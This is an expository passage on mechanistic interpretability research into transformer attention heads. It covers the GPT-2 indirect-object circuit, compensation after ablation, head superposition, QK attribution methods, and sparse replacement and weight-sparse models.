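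The circuit also suggests how to make the model fail. The model identifies the wrong name by detecting that it occurs twice, so repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence like "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, whereas an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues admit that one could have thought of such examples without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" in these sentences, a behaviour their analysis does not cover.

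*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets only 79.7 per cent of its test sentences right. The lower figure probably reflects stricter scoring, in which the right name must score higher than every other token, not just the other name. The circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it predicts a name at all, and the right name has an average probability of only 49 per cent.

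### What the circuit leaves out

To test the whole circuit, the researchers left the MLPs intact and replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them at once left the model unable to do the task, so much of the computation may happen outside the heads.

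A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers did about as well on this test, so matching the model's performance is not enough to single out one circuit. Wang and colleagues also ran a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything relevant, both should get worse by the same amount. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But when they searched for sets that would make the two differ, they found some with a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes in no obvious way, and the researchers could not explain them.

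### Compensation after ablation

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. They removed all the name movers at once to check that they had not missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads had taken over. Of the eight heads that now mattered most, four had already behaved much like name movers, two had attended to both names equally and copied both, and two had mainly copied the subject, which is the wrong answer. The researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that encourages redundancy by randomly switching off parts of the network.

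*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same kind of behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that used DeepMind's Chinchilla design and was trained without dropout. So dropout is not necessary for compensation, although it may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

Researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, to measure the importance of each attention block and MLP in two ways. The direct effect is what the sublayer's output itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they replace the output with outputs from other prompts and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is unexpected because replacing the output should also disrupt later layers that rely on it, making the total effect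 at least as large.

Later layers respond in two ways. Another attention block may contribute more than before, as block 20 did after the researchers ablated block 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which normally push the preferred token's logit down, also push less when the attention output that raised it is missing. With invented numbers, the two responses could add up like this:

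| Contribution to the logit | Intact model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention block | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later attention block | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Late MLPs | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The block contributed 2.0, but removing it causes a drop of only 0.6. The network compensates for the other 70 per cent, about the proportion McGrath and colleagues measured at the middle layers. The balance between the two responses changes with depth, and at layer 23 of 32 almost all of the compensation came from the MLPs. A small drop after ablation therefore doesn't prove that the network has a spare head for the job, because the network may only have less to suppress.

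McGrath and colleagues suggest that other components may be more likely to compensate for the removal of a component when it is important. If so, ranking components by the damage their removal causes would understate the importance of the ones that matter most. Measuring direct effects also has limits, because it misses whatever a head does through later layers and counts in full an output that later MLPs will partly undo.

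One remedy is to hold the later components fixed during the intervention. Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating "Sally" after "Aunt". When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. This suggests that, when not frozen, some of those heads' attention patterns shifted in ways that offset the change.

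McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention blocks, so their results do not show which heads respond or what those heads respond to. The purpose of the compensation is also unclear, because nobody ablates a model in normal use. The researchers speculate that gradient descent sometimes breaks a component during training, which would make backups useful, but did not test this.

### Layers that partly cancel each other

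A residual stream is easiest to interpret if most of what each layer writes stays there. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) show that in many newer models the next layer cancels some of it, even without any ablation. They compared the vectors that different layers (attention block and MLP together) add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors from neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or pointed in similar directions.

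If the contributions of two neighbouring layers are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 between them means that the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. This is far from chance, since two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.016 in size. But the layers could also oppose each other because they respond to the same input in opposite ways. To rule this out, the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution and found that the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion.

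The later layer's correction fully cancels some directions, reinforces a smaller number and leaves others alone. Patrawala and colleagues take this to mean that one layer writes candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. Tokens whose meaning depends on their surroundings received more corrections. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break received 12.4 corrections on average and the word "sustainability" received 7.6. This fits the interpretation but does not show that the removed features failed to fit the context.

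The effect develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, a model with public training checkpoints, it was absent after 5 per cent of training and visible after 21 per cent. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack it, perhaps because of where their designs apply dropout. GPT-2, the model whose heads researchers have studied most closely, may therefore be easier to interpret than most of its successors. In models that show the effect, a head's direct effect on the logits can be misleading even in middle layers, long before the late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues identified. Attention blocks and MLPs both contribute to the correction, but how it relates to particular heads is still unknown.

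### One head with several functions

Compensation makes it hard to measure what a head contributes. A more basic difficulty is that a head may not correspond to one function. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "attention superposition" both for heads that contain several functions and for functions spread over several heads. Successor heads, for example, turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but they also help to form acronyms and copy tokens. The paper also cites a study that left more than 90 per cent of GPT-2's heads uninterpreted, but this is weaker evidence because the analysts may have missed what those heads do.

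A head's OV circuit can carry many kinds of information, but the head has only one attention pattern at each position, so everything it moves comes from the same source tokens in the same proportions. If two functions need different source tokens, they have to compete for attention weight within a single softmax.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tried to separate the functions using the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

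$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each part reads the input along one direction, scales the result by $\sigma_k$ and writes it along another direction. The input directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the output directions. In GPT-2 small, a head's QK matrix has 64 such parts. Its OV matrix has 65 because the researchers included the bias terms.

They gave every part in every head and MLP a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1. Then they trained the masks, leaving the model's own weights alone, to keep the predictions close to the original while using as few parts as possible. In the OV and MLP matrices, a masked part received its input from an altered prompt instead of falling silent. The results differed between tasks:

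| Task | Parts removed | Same output as the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 91.3% | 77% |
| Gender of a pronoun | 96.8% | 86% |
| Greater number | 95.2% | 33% |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that a few directions are enough to preserve the model's behaviour. This is fair for pronouns, where accuracy fell only from 77 to 75 per cent, but on the indirect-object task it fell from 79 to 70 per cent. On the greater-number task, the output matched in only a third of cases, although this is a harsh measure when many different numbers would be correct.

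They then examined head 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0), one of the name movers. One of its directions separated names from actions, with values near 2.8 for "Jerry" and "Mary" and below −4 for "went" and "gave". Another responded to names wherever they occurred, often more strongly at the first mention. A third responded to the first token of the text and almost nothing else.

These three directions are only modest evidence that the head has three functions. Two of them respond to names, and a name mover has to find names as part of its task. The decomposition always produces directions at right angles, but the functions a model has learned need not be at right angles. If two parts have equal $\sigma_k$, the decomposition does not determine their directions, because any rotation within their plane is also valid. The researchers labeled each direction by the tokens that activate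 it, and they acknowledge that the method does not establish what each direction causes. They did intervene on the pronoun task, where changing the strength of certain directions flipped the prediction between "he" and "she" every time.

### Separating two reasons to attend

A more direct test starts from a suspected reason for attending and asks where the head encodes it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect many queries and pair each with a key that matches it in some respect, such as category, and with one that does not. Everything else should stay the same on average. For each group they average the products of every query number with every key number, and then subtract:

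$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q\,k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q\,k^\top \mid \text{no match}]$$

Suppose that queries and keys consist of two numbers. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals. The second has nothing to do with category and is always 1 in queries and 2 in keys. Averaging over both categories gives

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

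The irrelevant number cancels, and the remainder shows that category is stored in the first number on both sides. In a real head, the feature may lie along any directions, so the researchers find those directions with a singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$. Unlike Ahmad and colleagues, they decompose a matrix that already isolates one feature.

They first trained a single attention head to find which of 16 items matched the query on two hidden variables. The method recovered the number of dimensions for each variable as long as both variables fit into the head together. When they did not fit, the head overlapped them and the method no longer separated them correctly.

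Lee and colleagues gave Llama 3.1-8B Instruct prompts that put things in boxes and then ask, for example, which box the jam is in. An attention head could find the answer by the word "jam", or by order, since the second thing goes with the second box. The order feature took up two or three dimensions and the word feature nine or ten. The researchers swapped the relevant part of the key between the right box and another one. Swapping either feature moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

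This is better evidence that one head has several functions than the labels for head 9.6 are, because the attention followed the swapped features. But the experiment measured where the heads attended, not whether the model's answer changed, and the two features left part of the scores unexplained. A researcher must also decide in advance which features to look for, so the method can confirm a suspected reason for attending but cannot list all the reasons.

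### QK attributions

With a dictionary of features that covers the whole residual stream, researchers don't have to guess. Anthropic had used such dictionaries in attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. The early graphs, like the one for the "Aunt Sally" prompt, held the attention patterns fixed and added up the influence of all heads, so they didn't show which heads had moved information or why those heads attended where they did.

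Kamath and colleagues filled in both gaps. They first trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, on the residual stream at every layer. Let $a_f$ be the strength of feature $f$ at the destination, $b_g$ the strength of feature $g$ at the source, and $u_f$ and $u_g$ their directions. Leaving out the scaling factor, the attention score becomes

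$$s_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g\,\big(u_f^\top W_{QK}\, u_g\big) + \text{constant and error terms}.$$

Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features made the head attend. In "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", one strong pair links "Mary" to "the token after Mary", and another links names of aunts and uncles to each other. The two pairs interact little, so the score combines two separate reasons to attend to "Sue".

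The next step is to find the heads that carried a given influence. For a source feature with strength $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature with $a_t$ and $v_t$, head $h$ contributes

$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_t^\top W^h_{OV}\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ij}.$$

This works only between neighbouring layers. Over five layers with 12 heads each, there are $12^5$, or nearly 250,000, chains that use one head per layer. Having features at every layer avoids the problem, because each link then passes through a single layer. However, the influence passing through MLPs is then no longer linear, so a graph may describe only the particular prompt.

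One case study asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" One might expect the model to recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with "yellow", but the researchers found no clear sign of this. Instead, two groups of heads attend from the colour word to "banana" under opposite conditions:

| Heads | Effect of "yellow" with "banana" on the score | Effect of "red" with "banana" on the score |
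|---|---|---|
| Concordance heads | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Discordance heads | Lowers it | Raises it |

When the concordance heads attend, they produce a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes", while the discordance heads produce a feature for statements that do not fit, which leads to "No". The researchers tested this by weakening "yellow" and strengthening "red" in the queries of these heads only. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one of these heads could flip the answer.

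The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". The query contains a feature for numbers that are 5 apart, which fits "5" but not "6". In this case a head does look like a sensible unit, because it has one role across quite different subjects. The expanded weights give some support for this without reference to any features, since the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ tend to be positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. It is still unknown how many kinds of properties these heads can check and exactly what their OV circuits use as input.

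The method cannot automatically explain why competing positions lose, and it has other gaps. Its error terms contain whatever the dictionary fails to capture. For a question about the end of the Second World War, this included how the model had worked out which option was correct. In models that rotate queries and keys to encode position, the attention score also depends on the distance between tokens, which the features do not contain. Kamath and colleagues left this out when they analysed induction, although one might expect a head to prefer the most recent match.

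### A character count shared between heads

Some quantities seem to have no dedicated attention head. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not letters, so it must compute the number of characters in the current line. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the line has reached 42. Adding "tin" would bring it to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model starts a new line.

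The character count is a running state, but it is easier to track than the order of five cups because the token lengths add up to the same total in any order. The model therefore does not need a chain of updates. After layer 1, a linear probe could already predict the count accurately ($R^2$ = 0.985). More detailed probes were off by about five characters, so the count is approximate.

The model stores the character count along a curve. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a curve that twists through six dimensions, which captured 95 per cent of the variance. A single direction would not separate the values well enough, and a separate direction for each value would require too many dimensions. Many heads each add a piece of the curve, because no single component's output varies enough to produce all of it. Removing one of these heads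 would probably distort the count without showing that the model counts characters.

Other heads compare the count with the line width. Their QK matrices rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a certain distance from the end of the line. For a simplified version, place both numbers on a circle where each character is a step of angle $w$. If a head rotates the count $c$ forward by $d$ characters before comparing it with the width $L$, its score is

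$$\cos w(L - c - d),$$

which is highest when exactly $d$ characters remain. This is the same trigonometry as in modular addition. With steps of 6 degrees and 8 characters left, heads with offsets of 0, 10 and 20 would have scores of 0.67, 0.98 and 0.31. Each score alone is ambiguous, but together they locate the distance more precisely. The model also uses several heads with different offsets.

Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model relies on the count. In three early layers, they replaced the part that encodes 42 characters with the average for another count, and the line-break prediction changed accordingly. Changing only the six dimensions was enough. Removing those dimensions greatly affected line-break predictions but had little effect on predictions of other tokens.

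For this behaviour, the curve is a more natural unit than any head. But the researchers could find the curve because they knew which quantity to look for and could label every token with that quantity's true value. They say the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and may be hard to apply to concepts that cannot be expressed as a number.

### Sparse replacements and sparse training

A different response to the problem is to build a network with better units. The method of He and colleagues leaves the language model as it is and trains a substitute for each attention block, which has to reproduce the block's output. The substitute, called low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, has hundreds of times as many heads, but each can write along only one direction $w_o$. Its output at position $i$ is

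$$z_i\, w_o, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j),$$

so a single number, $z_i$, describes what the head does there, and the sum shows which tokens it came from. Only the heads with the largest values of $z_i$ contribute at each position:

| | Heads per layer | Heads used per token | Parameters per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, original | 12 | 12 | 2.25 million |
| Pythia-160M, Lorsa | about 6,000 | 64 | 18 million |
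| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 32 | 32 | 64 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Lorsa | about 32,000 | 128 | 512 million |

One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". It corresponds in almost equal parts to two of the original heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, several heads together bring numbers into an addition. For "36+62=", one head responds if the first number is between 27 and 43, another if it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and a third if it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Models trained on modular addition identify an answer in a similar way, by combining several overlapping groups.

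About a quarter of the Lorsa heads drew on more than one original head, so most functions may still belong mainly to one original head. In Pythia-160M, however, 6,000 functions in 12 heads would mean 500 per head. The researchers chose the number 6,000, so it isn't a count of the model's real functions, but even a much smaller number would mean many functions per original head.

The substitute has eight times as many parameters as the original block but only approximates it. It also simplifies the OV circuit much more than the QK circuit. Performance dropped when He and colleagues gave the QK circuits fewer dimensions, so they kept the original size and let groups of 64 or 128 heads share one attention pattern. The heads in some groups had nothing obvious in common, so unrelated functions still share a pattern there. In 24 automated comparisons with features from sparse autoencoders, Lorsa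 heads were easier to interpret in 6 and harder in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa heads are therefore about as easy to interpret as those features, and they also show where the information came from.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each component has few connections. They then removed as much of each model as they could without losing a given skill. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with a similar loss on text. Removing only the circuit from the full model severely damaged the skill. In a comparable test, GPT-2 small still largely performed its task after its name movers were removed, although the tasks and the number of parts removed were different.

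A sparse model has to be trained specially, and its sparsity limits how well it can model language. It also does not automatically explain models already in use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations at each layer. The predictions remain good when a text passes through some layers of one model and some of the other. This suggests that corresponding layers hold similar information, though not necessarily that they compute it in the same way.

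*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up study, tested whether single weights, rather than whole heads or neurons, have a recognisable purpose. It found one for a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models. The same procedure explained far fewer weights in dense models, including Pythia-70m. A weight in a dense model can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each, and heads present the same difficulty on a larger scale.
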